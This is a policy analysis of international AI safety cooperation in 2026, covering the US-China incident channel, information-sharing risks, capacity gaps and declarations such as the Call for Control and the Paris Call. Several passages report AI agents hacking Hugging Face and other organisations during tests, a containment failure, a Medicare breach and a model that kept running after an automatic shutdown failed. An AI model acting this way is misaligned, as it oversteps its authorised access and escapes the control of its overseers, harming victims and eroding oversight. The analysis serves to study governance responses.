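California state senator Jerry McNerney, interviewed for the post, suggests that California could move faster than Washington, building trust and a framework that others might later adopt. The idea has some practical basis, because several leading developers are based in California and the state already receives some incident reports by law. But the law provides no way to share those reports abroad, and a state cannot conduct the country's foreign policy. California could more easily share what it has learned from writing reporting rules than warnings about live incidents.

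### Where the channel stands

The dialogue qualifies as contact, the lowest of the six degrees of linkage, because the two sides have met and planned another round. It is unclear whether the incident channel also qualifies, because neither government has said publicly whom the other should call, though they may have exchanged names in private.

The two countries do not yet share a vocabulary, as the dispute over "super intelligence" shows. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices could lead towards shared methods, but a general account of how each country tests models would fall well short of that. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Agreement on those requirements would bring the two countries' rules closer together, but it would link their regimes only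 if each side also used the other's test results.

The understandings on nuclear weapons and military decisions are promises of restraint. They do not count as linkage, because neither government has to use or act on anything the other produces.

The channel fits most of the prediction that rivals link last, and only to avoid disaster. Both governments accepted a way to warn each other while they kept test results to themselves and fought over chips. The "last" part fits less well, since many friendly governments in different regions appear to have no agreement on AI incidents, perhaps because they do not expect a partner to mistake an accident for an attack. The United States and China do fear that mistake, which gave them a reason to agree on a channel before they had worked out how to use it.

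## What limits engagement across regions

Rivalry explains much of why the United States and China tell each other so little about AI, but cooperation is also limited between friendly governments on different continents. They mostly just compare test methods, and few have agreed how to pass on an incident report. Researchers point to five obstacles: shared information may leak, the same words mean different things in different laws, many countries have few people who can test a model, a handful of companies control access, and politics is unreliable. Each obstacle affects some kinds of link much more than others.

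### Secrets and dangerous knowledge

An institute cannot take back a test result once it has sent it abroad. If the result leaks, a hostile group may learn from it which line of research is worth pursuing. An attacker can also use an evaluator's method for drawing out a dangerous ability.

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International*, Thurnherr (2025) proposed rules for what the British and American institutes should share with the rest of the Network, which was then new. Under these rules, an institute would ask two questions about each kind of information. Would sharing it expose company property or other sensitive material, and so lose a developer's trust? If it leaked, would it advance AI capabilities or endanger national security? If both answers are clearly no, the institute should share the information by default. If either answer is yes, it should withhold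 the information from the group, though it might still tell a trusted ally. If an answer is unclear and neither is yes, the institute should decide case by case.

| Treatment | Information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed test methods; results that the institute shares after a model's release |
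| Hold back from the group | Results on unreleased models; access to those models; model weights and other company secrets; detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

Definitions of an incident are in the top row, and some of the most serious incident reports are in the bottom row. Two governments could therefore agree on what counts as an incident at almost no risk, but still refuse to tell each other about a break-in at a leading developer. Thurnherr suggests that less detailed versions of such reports might be safe to share.

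The risk of sharing a file depends on how many institutes receive it as well as on what it contains. Suppose each institute has a 1 per cent chance a year of leaking a file, independently of the others. Sending the file to one partner creates a 1 per cent risk, while sending it to all nine of a Network member's partners creates a risk of 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6 per cent. If only two or three of the nine can use the file, most of the extra risk brings no benefit. This is a good reason to share sensitive results in pairs, as Britain and the United States have probably done, and to use the wider group for sharing methods.

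*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers the harder case of governments that distrust each other. It warns that joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, reveal national secrets unrelated to AI, or let a hostile partner plant a hidden flaw in something both sides use. It assesses four areas of research for these dangers and concludes that verification and protocols are easier to share than evaluations and infrastructure.

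Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. The two sides can limit it to claims they have already made to each other. The Open Skies Treaty set a similar limit by allowing observation flights over other members' territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Protocols, meaning written procedures and standards, mostly record what both sides already know. Evaluations are riskier than either because better ways of drawing out a model's abilities can also improve its performance. For example, evaluators found that models did better on many tasks when told to think step by step, and some developers now build that instruction into their models. A joint test may also give a partner privileged access to the model and the computers it runs on.

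A Cold War example suggests that safety technology is easier to share when explaining it doesn't reveal dangerous information. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Many AI tests are harder to share safely. A good test of whether a model can help build a weapon contains questions that only a weapons expert could write, so sharing the test could reveal dangerous knowledge.

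Thurnherr would share testing software freely, and Bucknall and colleagues see little risk to secrets in software such as Britain's Inspect. The two papers seem to disagree about infrastructure because Bucknall and colleagues also count shared computing centres, which a rival could use to train dangerous models. Both papers treat incident definitions as a promising subject.

Neither paper measures how often shared material leaks, so the size of the danger is a matter of judgment. Secrecy seriously limits the exchange of detailed incident reports and of results for unreleased models, but it is a poor reason not to agree on what an incident is or which facts a report should contain. Institutes already deal with part of the problem by publishing their methods without the hazardous details. Researchers have also built early versions of secure testing environments that keep an evaluator's questions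 private. These could eventually let one institute test another country's model without either side revealing its secrets.

### The same words for different things

Guo and Zhang examined whether "safety" means the same thing in American, European and Chinese policy by counting the words that appear near it. They studied official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They used a computer program to find which words appeared within the same 15-word stretch more often than chance would predict.

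The score for a pair of words x and y is log₂[P(x, y)/(P(x)P(y))] divided by −log₂P(x, y), where P(x) is the share of windows that contain x and P(x, y) is the share that contain both. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means neither ever appears without the other. For example, if "safety" is in 100 of 1,000 windows and "health" is in 50, they would appear together in five windows by chance, which gives a score of 0. If they appear together in 40 windows, the score is 3 divided by 4.64, or about 0.65.

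In the European texts, "safety" was most closely tied to "health", with a score of 0.517. In the American texts it was closest to "robustness" (0.383), followed by "reliability" (0.342). In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang also looked for the terms with the most influential connections, which they take as a sign of how each government acts. The European terms concerned certification, the American terms were fields such as education and employment, and the Chinese terms concerned generated content and its labelling.

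One paper concludes that the EU certifies a product, the United States improves the reliability of a system, and China keeps a social and technical infrastructure stable. It argues that officials can understand each other's documents and still be unable to use each other's findings, and that technical adjustments alone won't solve this.

The American part of this evidence is thin. In the published table, "robustness" and "reliability" each fall into only 15 windows. A single mention falls into 15 windows as the window slides past it, so each word probably appears once. Judging by the scores, the American texts produced only about 2,000 windows, compared with about 7,400 for the EU, so one sentence can shape the American result. The European finding is firmer because "health" falls into 975 windows. Guo and Zhang don't give the number of documents, and they acknowledge that officials may not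 apply policies as written. President Trump has also revoked the one American document they name.

A larger problem with applying the study to linkage is that its texts cover AI in general, including hiring, schools and labels on generated images, while testing institutes and incident teams deal with narrower questions. If a Chinese official warned that a model's answers threatened social stability, an American colleague might offer little help, because the American could regard the same answers as protected speech. But if the official reported that an AI agent had used a stolen password to enter a bank's server, both would recognise an intrusion.

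Chin, Raho and colleagues (2025), in *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*, compare China, South Korea, Singapore and Britain for the United Nations University. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, funded the work. The comparison covers self-driving vehicles, education and cross-border data flows, so it bears only indirectly on tests of advanced models. Chin and colleagues identify barriers including inconsistent rules, incompatible technical systems, the lack of global coordination and limited input from poorer countries. They add that the same term can mean different things, since "privacy" and "security" have no universally accepted definitions.

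One proposed remedy is for developers to disclose how a system works and how people use it. Each country could then judge those facts by its own principles, which avoids the argument about words. Another is for each country to have one coherent body for dealing with other countries. That would help especially with China, where several agencies share the work.

Differences in meaning matter less as the subject becomes more specific. Despite the gap that Guo and Zhang describe, the EU and the United States both helped write guidance on automated testing, because the guidance explains how to measure an ability without deciding whether a model is safe. The differences matter again in mutual recognition, because a government that accepts another's finding that a model is "safe" also accepts that government's idea of safety.

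### Unequal capacity

Even when governments agree on terms, each needs people who can do the work. The most detailed recent comparison, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators using public information up to 31 August 2026. It counts how many countries have "relatively stable arrangements" for each task.

| Task | Countries, out of 24 |
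|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies and sharing test protocols | 14 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises | 7 |
| Incident reporting and near-miss sharing | 6 |
| Risk mitigation and control over deployment | 5 |

Governments are much more likely to attend international meetings than to have a way of warning one another. The gap is even wider for pairs of countries than for individual countries, because a link requires both countries to take part. The 24 countries form 276 possible pairs. If 14 countries take part in international bodies, 91 pairs can meet there. If seven have arrangements for cross-border notification, only 21 pairs, or about 8 per cent, have them on both sides.

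The report's authorship is largely Chinese. Its writing group works for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference or for Chinese research institutions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, co-leads the programme with Zeng Yi of Renmin University, and foreign experts contributed, but so did Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. China is one of the countries assessed, so the report's warning not to treat its results as a ranking is sensible.

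The scoring rules affect the numbers too. A country gets credit only for rules that specifically mention AI, so a country that would handle a rogue agent under general cybersecurity law can score badly. Missing public evidence counts as a no, which disadvantages governments that cooperate through intelligence channels. EU law counts for France, Germany and Italy, so one regulation can raise three scores. The report also finds that fewer than 30 per cent of countries have stable arrangements for mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. That measure includes membership of general accreditation schemes, so the figure doesn't show that these countries accept one another's tests of AI models.

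Wealth explains part of the difference. The 13 high-income countries score higher overall, but the eight upper-middle-income countries score about the same as the three poorer ones. Three countries are too few to conclude much about poorer states, and one of them is India, which has far more technical expertise than most countries at its income level.

The countries that develop the most AI models do not always spend the most on public testing bodies. In a commentary for the Slovenian newspaper Delo, Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the American testing centre, CAISSI, at $15 million and that of Britain's AISI at nearly $90 million. They also cite Stanford's AI Index, which counted 59 notable models from American developers in 2025 and one from British developers. The United States therefore spends about a sixth as much as Britain on its main testing body, although American companies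 release most of the models that need testing. The comparison leaves out spending by other American agencies and the companies themselves, but it still suggests that Britain has something to offer Washington, which would be a better basis for access than goodwill.

Countries have tried to narrow the gap by publishing test software, training officials and dividing up joint exercises. This helps, but sharing also takes capacity, because somebody has to choose and prepare what to send. Thurnherr also warns against removing all duplication. If every institute relies on the same method, they may all miss the same fault, so a small country's independent test can be useful even when a larger institute has already run one.

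Many countries lack the capacity to contribute to tests or joint responses, though naming a contact takes little capacity. Money can reduce this obstacle more easily than the others. A country with no evaluators could start by assigning one trained official to receive reports, which costs much less than building an institute.

### Access by permission

Even a well-funded institute needs access to models, which it usually gets through a developer's agreement that the developer can later withdraw. Thurnherr warns that a company may later withhold information if it thinks an institute has shared the company's secrets too widely, and that an institute without legal powers may not even know what to ask for. Sharing freely with foreign partners could therefore reduce the information an institute receives and can pass on.

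The developer's home government can also intervene, as the US government did when it asked American companies to keep new models from Britain. AISI's larger budget could not make up for its lack of access to those models.

American law gives foreign institutes little to rely on. According to Delo, bills in Congress on incident reporting and oversight of advanced models have stalled. A voluntary White House accord with leading technology companies commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it doesn't require them to notify a regulator and sets no reporting deadline. The accord also appears to leave most testing to the companies, and Lee and Hedlin ask whether any government body would have enough computing power to check the results.

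The Chinese government has more power over its companies. Officials from the cyberspace administration and the state planning commission have visited Chinese AI companies to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, are working on a scheme that would sort models into three zones. Developers could publish green models in full. They would have to release yellow models gradually, with controlled access for vetted researchers, and hold red models for a review.

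Such a scheme could make Chinese models safer but also harder for foreigners to examine. Foreign institutes can now test many Chinese models without permission because the companies publish the weights. If the strongest models moved into the yellow zone, evaluators in London or Singapore would need approval as vetted researchers. They would then depend on Chinese developers and officials much as they now depend on American ones.

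Lee and Hedlin propose binding rules for testing advanced models in the United States. They also propose that an industry association or government agency choose and pay outside auditors, so that the auditors don't depend on the company they examine. This would make the American government's knowledge more reliable, but a British or Japanese institute would still need permission to see the auditors' findings.

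Other countries can pass their own laws, as the EU and South Korea have done, but these laws are most effective when a developer wants to sell a model in a large market. They do little to control a model that the developer uses only internally, like the one behind the Medicare breach. Dependence on developers and their home governments is the hardest of the five limits to overcome for unreleased models, but it barely affects models with public weights.

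### Politics and trust

Voluntary arrangements depend heavily on who is in office. The Trump administration could rename the American testing centre and change its mandate without a vote in Congress because no statute fixed the centre's original purpose. Any foreign partner that had planned around the old mandate had to adapt.

Even an agreement that protects secrets well can fail for political reasons. The Open Skies Treaty limited what each side could see and ran for almost two decades. But the United States left it in 2020 after accusing Russia of violations, and Russia left a year later.

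*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, an applied research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute, asked experts what prevents governments from preparing for severe AI risks. Its general survey had 17 respondents, including diplomats, technical experts, officials and academics. The main barriers they identified were a lack of political priority, legal authority, technical knowledge and common interests, and only the last of these has much to do with rivalry.

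The experts surveyed rated their own region's ability to anticipate and govern AI risks at 5.41 out of 10 on average. They also scored different groups on trustworthiness, openness and similar qualities. Academic and research bodies had the highest average, at 3.67 out of 5. Private companies, which governments have to rely on for most of their information, had the lowest, at 2.54.

In a survey of 17 people, Ebner and colleagues find that near-term cooperation is most feasible in capacity-building, incident reporting and shared categories of risk. These require no access to computing power and few sensitive technical details. In a sample this small, one person changes a percentage by almost six points. Few respondents worked for companies, many skipped the open questions, and the team struggled to recruit women and African experts. The survey is useful for identifying ideas that experienced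 people find plausible, but it is too small to show how widely experts share them.

The experts called incident reporting feasible, but the World Internet Conference found that only six of 24 countries have stable arrangements for it. By "feasible", the experts probably meant that the subject is not too secret for governments to discuss. A working system also needs a law or agreement that requires companies to report, an office to receive the reports, and a government willing to admit that something went wrong on its territory. A risk taxonomy needs none of these, so it should be easier to achieve.

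Scientists have kept working together through political disputes that stopped their governments from doing so. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of co-authors for Americans and remained so in later data. These contacts can produce common terms and test methods, but they can't commit a government to send a warning.

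Governments have tried to protect links from politics through written agreements, unofficial talks and meetings hosted by states that several camps trust. A statutory mandate would probably protect them better, because a new minister could not remove it alone. Political change affects how much partners can rely on a link more than whether they can start one. An institute that expects its partner's mandate to change can still exchange methods, which remain useful afterwards, but would be rash to close its own testing programme and depend on the partner's results.

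### Limits between friendly states

Friendly relations between governments make the limits on engagement easier to manage but do not remove all of them. Even if two governments on different continents each have a capable institute and neither fears that the other will exploit what it learns, the information they share could still leak to somebody else. Their laws may also define an incident differently. If the leading developers are in a third country, both institutes need permission from abroad. Either government may also lose an election.

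Weak incentives also limit engagement. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers and governments invest too little in coordinated response because many people share the benefits while a few bear the costs. The paper is mainly about developers' safety policies, but the argument also applies to states. Suppose a reporting system costs one country $10 million a year and saves each of ten countries, including the one that pays, $2 million. The total benefit is $20 million, but the country that builds the system gets back only $2 million. If all ten commit in advance to building one each, every country pays $10 million and gains $20 million.

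The Medicare breach fits this account well. Australia and the United States are close allies with secure channels for intelligence, and officials rated the breach as minor, so neither rivalry nor secrecy explains the delay. Requiring American developers to report such events would have required time and money from American companies and agencies, while Australia would have benefited in this case. Congress has little reason to prioritize such a requirement unless other countries offer Americans the same protection.

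Uncertainty weakens the incentive to cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players stopped contributing when they didn't know where the threshold for disaster lay. They understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate, but each expected the others to hold back. Governments face similar uncertainty over AI, since nobody knows how serious an incident must be before a partner will act on it.

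Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to reduce this uncertainty. A public authority would write a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file a plan for each. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts in the plans. An organisation that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond.

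The idea is untested, and it would be harder to apply between states. There is no authority above governments to collect a forfeited bond, and detailed plans could reveal weaknesses. Two friendly governments could start with one confidential scenario, such as a test agent from one country entering a health agency's server in the other. Each could write down who would send the warning, how soon, and what the receiving office would do with it.

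## Whether links grow gradually or after shocks

Small steps, such as two friendly governments planning together for one runaway AI agent, might add up over the years to a working link. Or governments might do very little until something frightens them, then promise a great deal at once. The two accounts imply different dates for agreements, so we can check them, although 2026 is the only year with many AI safety agreements.

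### A test for gradual growth

Growth counts as gradual only if it meets all three of these conditions. First, each step is small, meaning that a link moves up one degree on the six-step scale or adds one country or subject. Second, the steps are spread fairly evenly over time. Third, each step depends on the one before, as when two institutes exchange a confidential result because their earlier joint tests matched.

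If links form after shocks instead, we would expect a long quiet period, then several commitments within eight weeks of an alarming event. Eight weeks is a reasonable cutoff but an arbitrary one. Anyone applying the test should set the cutoff before looking at the dates, because a long enough window would include every commitment.

If alarms made no difference to when governments take steps, the share of steps falling in the eight-week windows after alarms would roughly match the share of time those windows cover. With two alarms in two years, the windows cover 16 of 104 weeks, or about 15%, so if governments take ten steps, one or two should fall inside by chance. Six or more would do so only about once in 600 cases.

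A cluster of new links can also come from the diplomatic calendar. National leaders gather at the UN every September whether or not anything has gone wrong, and they like to have agreements to sign. Judging whether a shock caused the cluster therefore requires knowing if the meeting would have taken place anyway, and if the shock changed what governments agreed there.

### Nineteen years to accept a factory inspection

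The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in May 1998, and it took effect that December. One annex covered inspections of medicine factories. French and American inspectors look for much the same things, such as clean equipment and accurate records. Exporters on both sides wanted to avoid a second inspection of the same plant.

The annex gave the two sides three years to confirm that their inspectorates were equivalent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to judge each EU member state separately and had not finished when the period ended in 2001, and the annex never came into operation.

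A scandal over contaminated heparin, a blood thinner made with ingredients from China, helped to revive the idea. The drug reached American patients in 2007 and 2008, and the FDA received reports of 81 deaths possibly linked to it. The agency could not inspect enough foreign factories. In 2012 Congress passed a law that let the FDA rely on inspections by capable foreign authorities, which would free its own inspectors for places like China and India. From 2014 FDA staff observed European inspectorates auditing one another, under a programme the Europeans already ran for themselves.

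The two sides agreed on a new annex in 2017. That November, the FDA began to accept inspections by eight member states. The number rose to 12 by March 2018, 20 by November 2018 and all 28, including Britain, by July 2019. The range of products also widened in steps. Ordinary human medicines came first, and veterinary medicines followed in 2023, at first for 16 member states. The parties left human vaccines and plasma products for a later decision.

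These steps were small, and each rested on an audit of the country concerned, so two of the three conditions hold. But the steps were not evenly spread, since nothing worked for almost 19 years and then 20 countries joined the first eight in 20 months. The alarm account fits no better, because the FDA accepted its first European inspection under the annex about nine years after the heparin deaths. The deaths gave Congress a reason to act, but the pace after that depended on the audits. No shift in power between the United States and Europe explains either the failure or the revival.

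This case is only slightly encouraging for AI evaluators, because recognition saved inspectors trips that the law required, whereas most AI testing is voluntary.

### How computer emergency teams multiplied

Cyber incident response began with a shock. On 2 November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet by the usual estimate. Within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency had funded a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Other organisations set up their own teams. When a second worm spread through a network used by NASA in October 1989, the teams found they had no good way to work together across institutions and time zones. In 1990 about a dozen of them formed the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST).

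FIRST then grew for more than three decades, to over 700 teams by the mid-2020s. A new team needs existing members to sponsor it, one of which normally visits it, so each admission depends on earlier ones. Teams joined without a treaty requiring it, because intrusions kept crossing borders and they needed someone to call on the other side.

The Asia-Pacific network grew gradually. Japan's coordination centre brought the region's computer emergency response teams together in Tokyo in March 2002, where they agreed to set up a standing group. They founded it in February 2003 as the Asia Pacific Computer Emergency Response Team (APCERT), with 15 teams from 12 economies. Two decades later it had about 33 teams from 24 economies, an increase of just under one team a year. Each member names a contact for urgent cases, and the teams practise together in a yearly drill.

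The plan for APCERT was almost a year old when the Slammer worm cut off much of South Korea's internet on 25 January 2003. The founding meeting followed a few weeks later, so anyone who had only those two dates would take APCERT for a response to Slammer. It is easy to make the same mistake about the agreements of 2026.

FIRST meets the test for gradual growth in the years after its founding, but not for the founding itself. Such growth can also reverse. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST suspended all its Russian and Belarusian members, some of which had spent years earning membership.

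### From Mythos to Hugging Face

The first alarm of 2026 came in April, before any harm had occurred, when AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. On 28 April Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said other countries were interested in the institute's work but named none that had asked for help, according to Reuters. She also said that Britain would work with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, and that best practice on evaluation would follow at the institutes' July meeting.

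Governments were already cooperating on AI before the summer's breach. According to a June readout from the Prime Minister of Canada (2026), Canada and France had agreed to seek "robust coordination on AI safety" under France's presidency of the G7. The Five Eyes countries jointly urged organisations that month to act on cyber risks from AI. On 17 June, leaders and AI executives held talks at the G7 summit in Évian, and the French presidency later described its November meeting as a continuation of them.

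Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic and Meta then revealed that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Google also confirmed a containment failure. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest of September's news, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had gone beyond acceptable bounds. On 20 September, an automatic shutdown failed, and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it manually.

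After the Mythos evaluation, governments wanted to know what a model could do, which an institute can find out by testing it. The Hugging Face breach raised the question of what agents had already done, which only the developers could answer. The later declarations therefore cover incident reports as well as testing.

### Six days in September

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting of ministers on 18 September. Accounts differ on who attended. The October British-Canadian text, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), refers to "like-minded ministers", while *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, a Canadian Press report published by Narcity, refers to ministers from the G20. The difference matters because China and Russia belong to the G20. No joint statement appears to have followed.

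Four days later Solomon discussed a "technology stability board" with G7 counterparts. It would assess models before release and resemble the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. Prime Minister Mark Carney had floated the idea the week before, and the board did not yet exist when Solomon spoke.

In between, on 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal at the UN. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has 22 signatories, made up of the president of the European Commission and 21 leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries (two are from Finland). They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports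 of serious incidents and make trusted evaluation available in every region. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The Call is not binding, creates no agency or testing regime, and does not define the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed both the Call and a brief on the loss of human control from the UN's scientific panel (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). The next day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for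 stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Two days after that, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel.

Five of the Network's ten members signed: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU. Most other signatories, such as Kazakhstan and Moldova, have no known institute that could carry out a joint test. The signatories include eight EU countries and governments in Africa, the Gulf, Central Asia and the Pacific. Governments give up little by signing, so the list is weak evidence of which ones would trust one another with secrets.

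Whether this episode meets the eight-week definition depends on the starting date. If the alarm was OpenAI's conclusion of 20 July, the eight weeks ended on 14 September, before any of these steps, and the ministers met four days later. If the alarm was the warning on 8 September from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, the ministers' meeting, the Call and the US-China agreement all came within 16 days. Several heads of AI companies had called for slower development in the meantime.

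Alarm probably built up over two months rather than arising from a single shock. The Call refers both to systems that had recently gained unauthorised access and to warnings from scientists and executives. But the UN's calendar set the date. Without the July breach, leaders would still have met in New York that week, and they might well have signed something about AI, though probably with less about incident reports. The Medicare breach cannot have influenced most of them, because Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public only on 23 September, two days after signing the Call.

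### The Paris declaration

President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 participants in Paris and by video on 9 November for a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which gives the fullest account of the French communiqué, lists the leaders of eight other countries, the US Treasury secretary, the UN and the OECD among the participants, but no EU representative.

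Six states signed the declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), drawing on the Canadian prime minister's office, also lists four civil society organisations and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Hugging Face signed too, so the signatories include both the victim of the July breach and the developer of the agents behind it. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* lists Japan as an endorser, but the Canadian list does not.

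Six states signed the declaration, so Macron overstated its support when he wrote that he had secured commitments "from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part but did not sign. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favoured more technical exchange on risk assessment but said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

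The commitments are more concrete than those of September. Signatories will use the Network's existing work to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository. They will also strengthen early warning and serious-incident reporting, and study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for cooperation. Developers promise to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to have a means of shutting the models down. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

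Only two of the six states, Canada and France, belong to the Network that the framework is supposed to build on, and they cannot commit its other eight members. The companies' signatures may matter more, because most institutes test models with the developers' permission. A promise of access from OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore help an evaluator in Oslo more than a promise from another government, provided that the US government doesn't object.

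Alarm did not enlarge the coalition. In February 2025, at a summit scheduled long in advance, 61 countries including China signed a broad statement on AI, while the United States and Britain declined, as Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* reported. Twenty countries signed the Call in September 2026, and six signed in November. Of those six, only France had not signed in September. Fewer countries signed as the texts became more specific, as one would expect if governments readily sign general statements but hesitate over anything their officials might have to carry out.

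### Statements and working links

A statement becomes part of a link between regimes only when it changes somebody's work. A useful test for each item in the 2026 record is whether a testing institute or an incident team now does something it did not do before.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Known change in the work of a testing or incident body |
|---|---|---|
| April | AISI evaluates Claude Mythos Preview | None outside Britain |
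| July | The Network finishes its guidance on automated tests | Evaluators have a common method to follow |
| 18 September | Canada convenes ministers | None |
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | None |
| 24 September | The United States and China agree on an incident channel | Perhaps an exchange of contacts, but neither side has published any |
| 13 October | Britain and Canada renew their partnership | A promise of more sharing, with no public record that it has begun |
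| 9 November | Paris Call | None so far |

The only clear change came from the Network's guidance, which was not prompted by the July breach. Kendall had announced the guidance's date in April, and the members had been working towards it since their first joint tests in 2024. The events that followed the alarm produced only promises. On this record, the news prompted political declarations but did not set the timetable for practical work on testing.

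The table can include only what governments publish. In a written answer of 28 September, reproduced in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the British government said that AISI works closely with foreign counterparts to share the latest information on what advanced models can do, especially where national security is involved. This describes a working link, and quite possibly an exchange of confidential results. But the answer does not say when the sharing began or name any partner, so outsiders cannot tell whether the summer's events increased it.

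It is also early, since by late November the Paris signatories had had less than three weeks to act on their declarations. By comparison, the FDA took three years to go from watching its first European audit to accepting an inspection. The declarations do not yet seem to have changed anybody's routine.

### Whether the shock only speeds things up

Much of what governments agreed in autumn 2026 was under way before July. Britain and Canada had worked together on testing since 2024. In June, France and Canada had agreed to coordinate, and the talks that led to the Paris Call had started at Évian. Even the US-China channel dated back to the Geneva talks of 2024. One could therefore argue that these links were growing gradually and that the breach only brought the agreements forward by a few months.

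If that is right, an alarm should lead to firm agreements where officials had already done preparatory work, and to little more than statements elsewhere. The record fits this fairly well. Britain and Canada, which had worked together for years, promised to use existing intelligence channels for sensitive reports. The technology stability board had no comparable preparation and was still under discussion in September.

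Finance offers a similar case, which Carney knows well as a former chairman of the Financial Stability Board. Rich countries set up the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. In April 2009, seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the G20 turned it into the Board, with more members and a stronger mandate. The G20 could move fast because it already had a body with staff and established ways of working. The closest equivalent in AI is the Network, which has shared methods but no authority over any company or member.

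The word "only" weakens the objection, because preparation can go unused for a very long time. The 1998 annex on medicines had a signed text, a procedure and exporters pressing for it, but it achieved nothing until deaths and an overstretched inspectorate gave the FDA its own reason to rely on Europeans. No one can know whether London and Canada would have agreed the same text if October had been calm. The two accounts are easier to combine than to separate, because gradual work determines what governments can agree on and a shock affects when they agree.

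A shock can also weaken links. In the same autumn, Washington made a short-lived request that American developers withhold new models from AISI. This fits neither the view that links accumulate steadily nor the view that alarm always brings governments together.

### Whether promises made in alarm last

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, does not object to the content of the Paris Call but told Global News that "it will never work" without regulators to follow it up. Libnanews notes that the French communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions. The commitments could lapse if the fear felt in the autumn fades and no office is funded to follow them up.

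One precedent is the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which governments set up in February 1999 to connect national coordinators in well over a hundred countries. They feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, when two-digit dates rolled over. The coordinators reported to one another through the night of the rollover, and very little went wrong. The centre had done its job and closed in March 2000. But a worldwide list of people who could discuss a technical failure at short notice also fell out of use, and nobody had a reason to pay for it.

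FIRST was also set up in response to an alarm, and it still exists. This is most likely because its members had intrusions to deal with every week and kept using their contacts, whereas the Y2K centre had only one event to prepare for. Links formed without a crisis can also fade, as the 1998 annex did when it lapsed in practice.

By that reasoning, an incident link should last longer if officials use it for small cases. There are many such cases if the Axios figure of tens of thousands is even roughly right.

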